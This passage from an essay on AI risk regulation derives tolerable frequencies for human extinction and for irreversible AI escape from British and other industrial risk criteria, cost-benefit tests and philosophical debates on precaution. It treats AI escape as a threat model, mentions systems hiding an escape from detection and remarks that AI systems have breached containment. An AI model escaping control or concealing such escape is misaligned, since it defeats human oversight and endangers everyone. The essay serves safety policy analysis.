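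| US Bureau of Reclamation, average deaths per dam | 1 in 8.3 trillion | 0.001 |
| Netherlands, F-N line with slope 2 | 1 in 69 billion trillion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

No actual year would match the averages in the last column. At one in a million, probably nobody would die of this cause for a very long time, and then 8.3 billion people would. HSE recognises that limits on individual risk can be insufficient, because a low average risk to each person may add up, across a whole population, to a total that society will not accept.

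Every row rules out an extinction frequency above 1 in 10,000 per year. This ceiling is lenient, but it requires no view about large accidents or future generations. It follows from the highest risk of death that Britain normally lets an industry impose on any one member of the public.

### Why the limits are so far apart

Most of the spread comes from the slope. The Dutch and British values of C differ only by a factor of ten, but for the same C, raising the slope by 1 divides the limit by N. Here N is 8.3 billion, so the limit falls by about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A limit on individual risk doesn't depend on N, so it behaves like a line with slope 0. The limits at the top and bottom of the table differ by almost nineteen orders of magnitude.

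A slight change in slope greatly changes the limit for extinction. If HSE raised its slope from 1 to 1.1 and kept C the same, the limit for extinction would become ten times stricter, while the limit for accidents with 100 deaths would become only 1.6 times stricter. Inspectors would hardly notice the smaller change, since estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten. Regulators chose their slopes for accidents that kill tens or thousands of people, and they could not have learned from that experience whether 1 or 1.1 was right.

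The flat lines avoid this problem, but they stop getting stricter beyond a certain number of deaths, so Australia's limit for an existing dam that could kill 200 people is also its limit for the death of everyone. The flat part reflects the level of safety engineers can assure for a dam, which is little guide to how much risk people should accept from a technology they could decide not to build.

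### What the extrapolation leaves out

The line in HSE's guide for inspectors runs only from 1 to 1,000 deaths, as Stanley and colleagues show. The table extends it to 8.3 billion deaths, which is 8.3 million times the guide's upper limit.

The British line also applies to one industrial activity at a time. HSE defines an activity as everything one company controls within a site boundary, or a single pipeline or railway line. An accident at a chemical site threatens only the people nearby, so each site can have its own allowance. An AI system that could cause extinction threatens everyone, wherever its developer is based. If ten developers each used the full allowance, everyone would face ten times the intended risk.

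None of these criteria counts people who have not been born. HSE lists "the fear of affecting future generations in an irreversible way" among the concerns that have no generally agreed weight. A regulator could try to include future people by adding them to N. The steep Dutch slope has a roughly similar effect, but it is too large to be a sensible allowance for future generations. With slope 1 and the Dutch value of C, N would have to be about 7 × 10¹⁹ to produce the Dutch result, and at roughly 130 million births a year, that many people would take more than 500 billion years to be born. The British number may well be too lenient, because it includes no allowance for future generations.

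The criteria also depend only on the number of deaths, although it matters more whether enough people survive for humanity to continue. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave 83 million people, who might rebuild. On a line with slope 1, the limit for that disaster is only about 1 per cent more lenient than the limit for extinction. *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

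Regulation also relies on people surviving to learn from its mistakes. In the last stage of its decision process, HSE checks, after a suitable interval, whether its controls worked and what lessons it can apply to later decisions. A regulator that set the limit for a chemical plant too high can tighten it after an explosion, but nobody would be left to do so after extinction, so the first limit has to be right.

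### Natural extinction as a benchmark

Among familiar dangers, the obvious one to compare with a limit on extinction is extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how high this natural rate could plausibly be. They based the calculation on *Homo sapiens* having survived for at least 200,000 years, rather than adding up the known hazards, because any list might miss one.

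If the extinction rate is μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years, so the same one-in-ten standard gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 per year.

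One objection to this method is that a long survival record might reflect luck, since only a species that has survived can examine its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, a species gains the ability to study its past through a chance event that is equally likely in any year, and correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction is small because, if extinction rates were high, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have developed it early and would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if science needs a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

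A limit of one in a million per year would raise an individual's background risk of death by only a ten-thousandth. For humanity as a whole, the same limit is slightly less than the upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year on the natural extinction rate, so an AI industry that met it could roughly double the risk of extinction, or increase it by much more if the natural rate is far below the bound.

A regulator could borrow the American rule for reactors, which limits the added risk to 0.1 per cent of the existing risk. If the existing risk of extinction is taken as 1 in 870,000 per year, the rule would allow an extinction frequency of 1 in 870 million per year, close to Hong Kong's cut-off. But this calculation also relies on an upper bound for the existing risk, so the correct allowance may be much smaller.

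In any case, a natural background risk does not justify an added one. People did not choose to live with supervolcanoes and cannot yet prevent an eruption, but they do decide whether to build an AI system. HSE's comparisons for individuals include gas, electricity and air travel, which people accept because they get something in return. They get nothing in return for the risk of an asteroid, so tolerating it is no evidence that they would accept an equal risk from a company. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that humanity's long record of survival gives no guarantee about dangers that our ancestors did not face, and AI is one of these.

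### From an extinction limit to an escape target

To turn a limit on extinction into a target for irreversible escape, a regulator divides it by the chance that an escape kills everyone:

escape target = extinction limit ÷ P(extinction, given escape)

The table does this for four of the limits above and three values of that probability. The values are illustrative because nobody has measured the probability.

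| Extinction limit per year | P = 0.5 | P = 0.1 | P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 830 billion | 1 in 415 billion | 1 in 83 billion | 1 in 830 million |

The choice of extinction limit affects the target far more than experts' strong disagreement about how dangerous an escaped system would be. The target is 83 million times stricter in the bottom row than in the top row, while it is 500 times looser in the optimistic column than in the pessimistic one.

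If a regulator cannot decide between two values of P, it should average them, weighted by its credence in each, and divide the extinction limit by the result. Suppose it gives equal credence to 0.5 and 0.001, and the limit is one in a million per year. The average is about 0.25, so the target is one escape in 250,000 years. If the regulator instead averaged the two targets in the table, it would allow an escape about once in 2,000 years, and the expected extinction frequency would be 125 times the limit. The higher value of P strongly influences the target even when the regulator gives it little credence. With 10 per cent credence in 0.5 and the rest in 0.001, the target is still about one escape in 51,000 years.

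The regulator then has to divide the allowance. Stanley and colleagues report that industry usually allots a tenth of the limit to any one accident scenario, on the assumption that there may be ten similar ones. If AI escape gets a tenth of a limit of one in a million, P is 0.1, and ten developers with 100,000 runs a year each share the result equally, the calculation is:

- extinction through AI escape: 1 in 10 million per year
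- escapes worldwide: 1 in 1 million per year
- escapes per developer: 1 in 10 million per year
- escapes per run: 1 in 1 trillion

Equal shares are simple but hard to justify if some developers build much more dangerous systems than others. It would make more sense to share out the extinction risk and then divide each developer's share by its own value of P. Suppose two developers each receive half of a limit of one in a million per year. If an escape by the first developer's system has a 0.5 probability of causing extinction, that developer's limit is one escape in a million years. If the probability for the second developer's system is 0.001, its limit is one in 2,000 years. Each developer then has a strong incentive to argue that its own systems could not kill everyone, so somebody else would need to choose P.

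A lenient target may also allow too many smaller disasters. If P is 0.001, a limit of one in a million a year allows an escape every 1,000 years. If one escape in ten kills at least 1,000 people, such a disaster happens once in 10,000 years on average. HSE's line allows an industrial site only one in 100,000 years. Anyone who thinks extinction is very unlikely after an escape should therefore check the target against the whole F-N curve, because the limit for a smaller death toll may require escapes to be rarer.

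### What is a lower risk of extinction worth?

To apply the gross disproportion test to extinction, one needs a value for preventing each death. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a set of studies for HSE, give the official value for road safety as £1.38 million in 2004 prices. A measure that reduces the yearly frequency of extinction by one in a million is then worth

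8.3 billion × 0.000001 × £1.38 million ≈ £11.5 billion per year.

At a round £2 million per death, which allows for some of the inflation since 2004, the figure is about £17 billion per year. These figures are then multiplied by HSE's disproportion factor. A factor of ten raises the lower figure from £11.5 billion to £115 billion per year.

The value per death is disputable, but no plausible change to it would alter the result much. Chilton and colleagues asked small groups to choose between increases in different risks of death, first without knowing the causes and then with the causes named. People clearly dreaded some deaths, such as those in train accidents and fires in public places, more than others. But these risks were also very low, which reduced people's concern, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers recommended the same value for all the causes studied. In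 a separate study, people gave priority to victims under 40 and to those who were not to blame for their own deaths. Without the difference in blame, preventing a death on the railway was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing one in a car. HSE itself doubles the value for deaths from cancer. These adjustments are tiny compared with the uncertainty about how far a measure would reduce the risk of extinction.

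The value may not mean the same thing when everyone dies. According to Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs*, the official figures for road deaths include the grief of relatives and friends, medical costs and lost output. Extinction would leave no one to grieve and no economy to lose output. The figures also reflect what people would pay to reduce their own risk in a world that carries on without them, so they omit whatever people would pay for humanity to continue. Applying a British value to the whole world is also an ethical choice, since people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety.

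The calculation could also include future generations, but the result depends on how much weight the analyst gives to later years. In 2001 HSE reduced the value of future benefits by 6 per cent a year and raised the value of safety by 4 per cent a year, because richer people pay more for it. Together these rates reduce the weight of a life by about 2 per cent for each year of delay. If births continued for ever at 130 million a year, all future people would then count for about as much as 6.8 billion people today, and the value of preventing extinction would not quite double. With no reduction, the total would have no upper bound. HSE warned that its usual assumptions may need re-examination for effects far in the future.

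### Does "reasonably practicable" still limit anything?

Whether the cost test limits what a developer must do depends almost entirely on how large the risk is:

| Yearly frequency of extinction that a measure removes | Worth per year at £1.38 million per death |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £115 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1.15 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | £11.5 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | £11.5 million |
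| 1 in 830 billion | £13,800 |

The first amount is more than the whole world produces in a year, so at that level of risk no precaution could be too expensive, including giving up the technology. The last is less than an engineer's salary, so a developer that had reduced the frequency to HSE's line would have almost nothing left to do.

In between, the test gives a definite answer only if we know how much a measure reduces the risk. Suppose better monitoring costs £1 billion a year. Its benefits equal its costs if it reduces the extinction frequency by about 1 in 11 million per year. With a disproportion factor of ten, a reduction of 1 in 115 million per year is enough to make the monitoring compulsory. One competent analyst could easily estimate a reduction above both thresholds and another a reduction below both, and no accident record would show which was right.

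The operator has to prove gross disproportion, so a developer that cannot estimate a measure's benefit cannot refuse the measure. HSE also assumes that an event will happen, and concentrates on the consequences, when the event's likelihood is very uncertain. A developer could not dismiss escape as too far-fetched to consider, either. HSE normally considers only reasonably foreseeable events, but it makes an exception when the consequences are large enough, and expects operators of major-hazard sites to consider severe earthquakes. HSE's guidance on sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, *COMAH Safety Reports*, says that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

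Taken together, these rules would require a developer to adopt nearly every measure that might plausibly prevent an escape. For an extinction risk of unknown size, "reasonably practicable" means almost the same as "physically possible". The "reasonably practicable" test would still be useful for rejecting measures that do nothing and for choosing the cheaper of two equally good ones. But it would not establish when a developer could stop adding measures, so developers would have to rely on a fixed frequency limit more than other industries do.

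The best counterargument is that delay may lead to deaths as well as cost money. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. If AI reduced everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 per cent of HSE's background figure of 1 in 100, it would save 830,000 lives a year. A precaution that delayed this benefit by a year would then cost more than £1 trillion, and the test would begin to limit precautions again. But this benefit is as speculative as the risk, and a delay only postpones it, while extinction would end it permanently. The argument also applies only to precautions that cause a delay, and many could secure the most dangerous systems without holding up those that save lives.

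### Who gains and who bears the risk?

The cost test adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a text for the process industries, notes that one group may benefit while another could be harmed. In Britain, Parliament resolves such conflicts on behalf of both groups, with expert advice and in consultation with the people affected. This works reasonably well for a chemical plant, because its neighbours and owners can vote in the same elections.

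An irreversible AI escape would put everyone in the world at risk. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if an American regulator sets the limit for an American developer, about 96 per cent of the people at risk live in other countries. Some of them will benefit from the technology, but the developer's investors and employees can expect much larger gains. Future generations have no say in setting the limit.

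Moving the hazard does not help either. Under HSE's approach, an operator whose safety measure transfers risk to other people must count that risk against the measure's benefits. A country that drives a chemical plant abroad makes its own citizens safer, but if it drives an AI developer abroad, its citizens face the same risk of extinction and it loses its authority over the developer.

### When competitors set the norm

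HSE relies on good practice, including guidance that an industry agrees for itself, because it assumes that whoever adopted the practice balanced cost and risk correctly. That assumption is doubtful for companies racing each other. If each company omits an expensive precaution because its rivals do, the common practice reflects the pressure to keep up, and an operator could follow it while everyone's risk remained far too high.

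For a new hazard without established good practice, HSE looks for other measures that would make the risk tolerable. If it finds none that "one could feel confident would work in practice", it considers a ban. Such bans are rare, because technology can control most risks. In 1967, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to keep away from workers because it turns directly from a solid into a vapour. Potters, by contrast, could replace raw lead glazes with safer ones, which became good practice and then a legal requirement.

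Regulators can also demand strict controls when the recorded risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that offer certain adventure activities. Deaths in these activities had been rare, and HSE says that formal licensing is normally for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. Public consultation confirmed that people wanted the stricter system. A lack of past deaths would therefore not prevent a regulator from licensing AI developers.

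HSE's treatment of railway fares suggests a reply to developers who may object that if they slow down, a less careful rival will build the same system. Higher fares might push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, but HSE does not expect a railway operator to take this into account, because the operator cannot control what those passengers do. It says the government may properly consider such effects. By analogy, a developer would remain responsible for its own systems, and a government would decide whether rivals' behaviour justified a more lenient rule.

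A government can also relieve the pressure by imposing the same requirements on everyone. HSE ignores an operator's ability to pay so that all companies compete on equal terms. Even so, Stanley and colleagues report that the British chemical industry feared very strict criteria would put it at a disadvantage in the world market. For AI, equal terms would require an agreement among all countries with capable developers.

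## Is any frequency above zero acceptable?

Every limit calculated so far permits extinction at some frequency, even if only once in 69 billion trillion years. Many people would object that the only acceptable frequency is zero. They may argue that the loss is infinite, that small risks add up to certain ruin, that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent, or that nobody can know the probability. Some of these arguments lead to a very low target instead of zero, and others would rule out every available choice, including not building AI.

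### Is extinction infinitely bad?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make the argument mathematically. They distinguish local harm from "ruin", a total loss with no recovery, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune or a species dies out. They measure harm as the total destruction over time, and count ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply and that people must avoid any action that could end in ruin.

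If extinction counts as an infinite loss, every option has an infinite expected loss, because every option carries some chance of extinction. Even if nobody ever builds advanced AI, an asteroid or a pandemic might still kill everyone. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is one in a million with AI and one in two million without it. Both expected losses are infinite, so comparing them cannot show which option is better. The same would be true if the chances were one in a million and one in two.

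A defender can repair the argument by replacing the infinite number with a rule that people must choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction and consider everything else only to break ties. This rule does rank the options, but it doesn't require zero risk from AI. If a system added one in a million to the yearly risk of extinction, and its work on vaccines removed two in a million, people would have to run it. Exact ties almost never occur, so the rule also almost always ignores everything except extinction. A government would have to accept any amount of poverty and disease to make extinction less likely by one in a trillion trillion.

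The loss is also probably not infinite, because humanity would not otherwise last for ever. At the upper bound on the natural extinction rate, 1 in 870,000 per year, humanity can expect to last another 870,000 years. With 130 million births a year, extinction would then prevent about 113 trillion births, 14,000 times the present population. Counting all these people on the British F-N line tightens the limit from once in 830 billion years to about once in 11 quadrillion years. A lower natural rate would tighten it further, but never to zero. If humanity could last for ever, some benefits could too. A permanent improvement in human life would then be infinitely good by Taleb and colleagues' own method, although they call the gains "necessarily finite".

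"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) permits some risk of ruin, although it doesn't give a numerical limit. It forbids a dangerous action unless there is "scientific near-certainty" that the action is safe, and near-certainty leaves some chance of ruin. It also treats some risks as "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations.

### Do small risks add up to certain ruin?

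Taleb and colleagues have another argument that works even if the loss is finite. Someone who takes a tiny chance of ruin, survives, and keeps taking it will eventually be ruined. If f_t is the chance of extinction in year t, given survival until then, the chance of surviving T years is

(1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_T).

If the annual chance of extinction stays at one in 10,000, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and only about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 100,000.

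But the yearly chance can fall over time. As long as no single year brings certain extinction, the chance of never failing stays above zero exactly when the yearly frequencies have a finite sum. Two facts prove this:

- Since 1 − f is never more than e^(−f), the chance of surviving T years is at most e^(−(f_1 + … + f_T)). If the sum grows without limit, this chance shrinks to zero.
- The chance of failing in at least one year is never more than the sum of the yearly chances. If the whole sum is finite, then from some year onwards the remaining terms add up to less than one, and some chance of permanent survival is left.

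With a constant frequency of one in a million per year, the sum of the annual frequencies grows without limit. A frequency that starts at 1 in 10,000 per year and halves every decade adds 0.001 to the sum in the first decade, 0.0005 in the second, and so on, for a total of 0.002.

| Years from now | Chance of extinction by then, constant 1 in 1 million | Chance of extinction by then, falling from 1 in 10,000 |
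|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.2% |
| No end | 100% | 0.2% |

The falling schedule is much better for humanity's distant future, but it is 20 times as dangerous over the first century. Half of its total risk comes in the first decade, when everyone would face the highest yearly risk that Britain normally lets an industry impose on a member of the public. A regulator could avoid this by combining the two schedules. If the limit stays at one in a million per year for a century and then halves every century, the total risk is only 0.0002. The ruin argument therefore supports a target that is both low and falling.

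A falling yearly chance of extinction is not always enough to prevent it in the long run. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 in the first year, 1 in 20,000 in the second, 1 in 30,000 in the third, and so on. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. Yet the total chance after a million years is only about 0.14 per cent, and it does not reach 50 per cent until a year whose number has about 3,000 digits. Knowing that extinction will eventually happen is therefore of little use without knowing roughly when.

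Even without AI, ruin is eventually certain if the natural extinction rate stays constant. If that rate is 1 in 870,000 per year, adding a constant annual risk of one in a million reduces humanity's expected future from 870,000 years to about 465,000. That loss is enormous, but a regulator can compare it with other losses.

The calculation also assumes that each year brings a new risk, but sometimes a probability describes ignorance about a fixed fact. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model has a flaw that would make it escape within a year, and it runs for a year without escaping, running the same model for more years adds almost no risk. Taleb and colleagues warn against relying on such a record, and compare it to calling Russian roulette safe because nobody died last time. Their warning applies strongly to AI, because one model's record may be weak evidence about the next model.

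### Can anyone reach zero?

The only certain way to prevent a capable system from escaping is not to build it. A developer that runs one cannot reduce the chance of escape to zero, because every barrier sometimes fails. It also could not verify a frequency of zero, since a record without escapes is consistent with a very low frequency too.

One developer's refusal to build a system does not eliminate the risk to the world, because others may build it. Even an international ban might not eliminate the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move underground or to less cooperative states, and signatories might cheat. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Enforcement might also require a control apparatus that makes governments more totalitarian.

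Suppose, using invented numbers, that under a ban a secret project has a 1 in 100 chance each year of running a dangerous system, and that such a system has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping. The escape frequency is then 1 in 10,000 per year. Supporters of a ban may be right that unrestricted competition would be far worse, but that is an argument for the lowest achievable frequency, which is above zero.

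Taleb and colleagues offer a more practical version of zero tolerance, which is to change the action so that it cannot cause ruin. They accept nuclear power in small quantities because the damage from an accident stays local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops because the crops can spread uncontrollably and cross-breed with wild plants, and nobody can then separate the two. They also favour boundaries that stop damage from spreading through a connected system.

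By the same test, a developer could run a model that is too weak to survive outside its own computers, but not one that could spread worldwide. Most AI systems would pass, which answers the common complaint that precaution would paralyse all progress. Zero tolerance means not running the systems that fail.

### What would people lose by refusing?

Advanced AI might make people much richer or help them live longer, and refusing to build it would give up those benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much extinction risk they might justify. In his simplest model, AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but also brings a yearly chance of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain,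 so running the AI for another year is worthwhile. At 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent and it is better to stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and survival matters more. The parameter γ measures how fast extra income loses its value. With γ = 1 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, people would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4 per cent.

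In a second model, all the extinction risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking. Where the AI reduces mortality, it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lower mortality | Infinite income | Infinite income and lower mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
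| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

All these figures are far above the 0.2 per cent total of the falling schedule. Even infinite income does not justify much risk when γ is 2 or 3, because extra income soon adds almost nothing to people's welfare. Longer lives justify much more risk, because avoiding ordinary deaths and avoiding extinction are the same kind of benefit.

The figures are also sensitive to how much weight the future gets. With γ = 2, infinite income and no reduction in mortality, Jones's formula simplifies to

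highest acceptable risk = (1/7) × r / (r + 0.02),

where r is the yearly rate at which future welfare loses weight, after allowing for births and deaths. At r = 0.02, the answer is 7.1 per cent. At r = 0.000001, it is about 7 in a million, and it reaches zero only when r does. Someone who cares almost equally about all future years would therefore accept very little risk for the sake of income.

If AI also halves mortality, more concern for the future instead raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90 per cent. Jones assumes that births continue at the same rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. If the number of births were fixed instead, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent. These results depend on treating a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that many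 people reject this, and that rejecting it could lower the acceptable risk.

#### How long should people wait?

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if

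(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the risk must be below a third.

This compares an immediate launch with never launching, but people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 20 per cent a year, r is about 0.22 and the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches 10 per cent.

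The answer changes if the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching with the other extinction risks humanity faces while it waits. Under this aim, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by no more than the risk of extinction from other causes in that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The table applies both rules to a system whose launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year.

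| Aim | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Most years of life for people now alive | 10% | 3 years |
| Survival of humanity, other risks 1 in 1,000 per year | 0.45% | 17 years |
| Survival of humanity, other risks 1 in 870,000 per year | 5 in a million | 47 years |

Safety work is unlikely to keep reducing the risk by a fifth each year for decades, so the last two rows only illustrate the difference. Neither rule sets the acceptable risk at zero, but it varies by a factor of about 20,000 depending on whose future counts and how dangerous the world is without AI.

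A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom's calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom writes that it does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations, whose lives are a large part of what extinction would destroy. Including them would probably greatly lower the acceptable risk, unless superintelligence also protected humanity from other dangers.

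Taleb and colleagues reject a similar argument for using genetically modified crops to reduce hunger. They compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, when there are safer ways to feed them. Ordinary medical research or less capable AI might also provide some of the benefits of superintelligence without the same danger. Bostrom partly agrees, finding that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could make a considerably longer wait worthwhile. The benefits of AI are therefore a good reason not to refuse it permanently, but a much weaker reason to hurry.

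### Who can consent for everyone?

Some people would reject the whole calculation because it lets gains to some people justify a risk to others. Taleb and colleagues write that consumers should refuse to let themselves or their descendants suffer for the mistakes of executives who chase quarterly profits. On the strictest version of this view, nobody may expose another person to a risk of death without their consent.

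Nobody could get consent from everyone exposed to a worldwide risk, as this rule requires. If all but one in a million people agreed, about 8,300 would still refuse. The rule would also forbid much of ordinary life, since drivers endanger pedestrians and airlines endanger the people under their flight paths without asking them. And people have good reasons to disagree about AI. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, while healthy and comfortable people should prefer to wait. Any launch date a government chose would therefore make some people worse off without their consent.

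Defenders can answer that failing to provide a benefit is less serious than exposing someone to a new danger. They can add that ordinary risks come with protections that extinction does not allow. People under a flight path can use the airline themselves, their families can claim compensation after a crash, and they can vote for stricter rules. After extinction there would be nobody to compensate, and most people at risk cannot vote in the country where the developer works.

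This reply is persuasive, but it concerns who chooses the target and who benefits from the technology. A limit that a developer sets for itself fails the test even at one in a billion, while a looser limit might pass if governments representing most of the world agreed to it and shared the benefits. Future generations cannot consent to either limit, but they also cannot consent to a decision not to build AI, so requiring their consent would rule out both building it and not building it.

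### What if nobody knows the probability?

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses what regulators should do under uncertainty, and mentions that some people place extinction through AI in this category. One possible answer is the maximin rule, under which regulators choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of running an AI system is extinction, and the worst outcome of not running it is slower economic growth, maximin forbids running it, however unlikely extinction is.

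Sunstein (2020), *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive only in special conditions, for example when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Precaution also contradicts itself when applied to everything, as Sunstein explains in *The Paralyzing Principle*. Every option carries risks, so a rule against taking any risk forbids them all, including doing nothing. The worst outcome of not running an AI system might also be extinction, through a pandemic that the system could have stopped or through a rival's system. Maximin then treats running the system and not running it as equally bad.

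Even if regulators compared only plausible worst cases, as a supporter might suggest, they would need at least a rough idea of the probabilities to decide which catastrophes are plausible and which are far-fetched. In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson made the stronger argument that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) examines that argument in detail.

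Regulators usually know something about a probability, and partial knowledge is often enough to apply a target. Suppose the limit is one in a million per year, and a developer can establish only that its system's escape frequency lies between one in a billion and one in 100. The developer has not shown that it meets the limit. If it has the burden of proof, as Taleb and colleagues propose, it cannot run the system until it has better evidence. The target still applies despite the uncertainty, but it may be a long time before the developer can show that it meets it.

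### Are some probabilities too small to count?

If people may ignore sufficiently small risks, a regulator could declare some very low frequency equivalent to zero and satisfy the critics. Philosophers call this the *de minimis* principle. Peterson has examined several ways to define a negligible risk, and Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, describe his objections:

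- *A fixed number, such as one in a million.* The choice is arbitrary, because it is hard to see why anyone should ignore that risk but not one that is 0.001 per cent larger.
- *Harm that nobody can detect afterwards.* Suppose three substances each add 0.5 percentage points to a person's risk of death. If the risk was almost zero before, doctors can tell who died from the substance. If it was already 10 per cent, they cannot distinguish the extra deaths from chance, although just as many people die.
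- *Risks no greater than natural ones.* Some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious.

The second definition would work especially badly for AI, because an escape would count as negligible if the system hid well enough. Peterson prefers a vague limit, with some risks clearly above it and others clearly below. He thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. The British F-N line allows extinction at a frequency of roughly one in a trillion per year, which over a lifetime is about a hundred times the risk in Peterson's example.

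Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even such a tiny risk matters if enough people face it. In a population of 10²⁰, a risk of one in a trillion to each person means about 100 million deaths. Anyone can make a risk look negligible by dividing it into small enough parts. If an activity is almost certain to kill one person in a large population, each town may find that its own share of the risk is below the threshold, so every town ignores a death that is almost certain to happen. A developer that assessed its AI system one run at a time could likewise ignore a risk that is large over a year.

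The alternative is to apply the threshold to the total risk to everyone over all time. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that real decision-makers cannot do this, because they would have to predict every other risk that people will add later. The task is somewhat easier for extinction, since everyone faces the same event and a regulator can set a total allowance in advance, as in the schedules above. But the regulator must then count every contribution to the total, however small, so the threshold no longer saves any work.

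Defenders of the de minimis principle have tried other versions. Aven and Seif call the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", a claim that Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) dispute in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, replaces the probability threshold with a test of how abnormal an event would be. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Smith's test would probably not help an AI developer. AI systems have already breached containment, so it is hard to argue that a more serious breach would be abnormal enough to ignore.

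A tolerable frequency doesn't depend on how this debate ends. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk, which means leaving it out of the decision, from accepting it after considering it. A patient may think a side effect is serious and still accept it because the medicine is worth it. Similarly, a regulator that sets a limit of one in a million per year can still require developers to reduce the risk below that limit.

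### Do existential stakes distort the calculation?

Other critics think talk of extinction already makes people too cautious. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026) argues that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. It recommends that analysts assess demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequences separately, because the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability. Its example is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before testing one.

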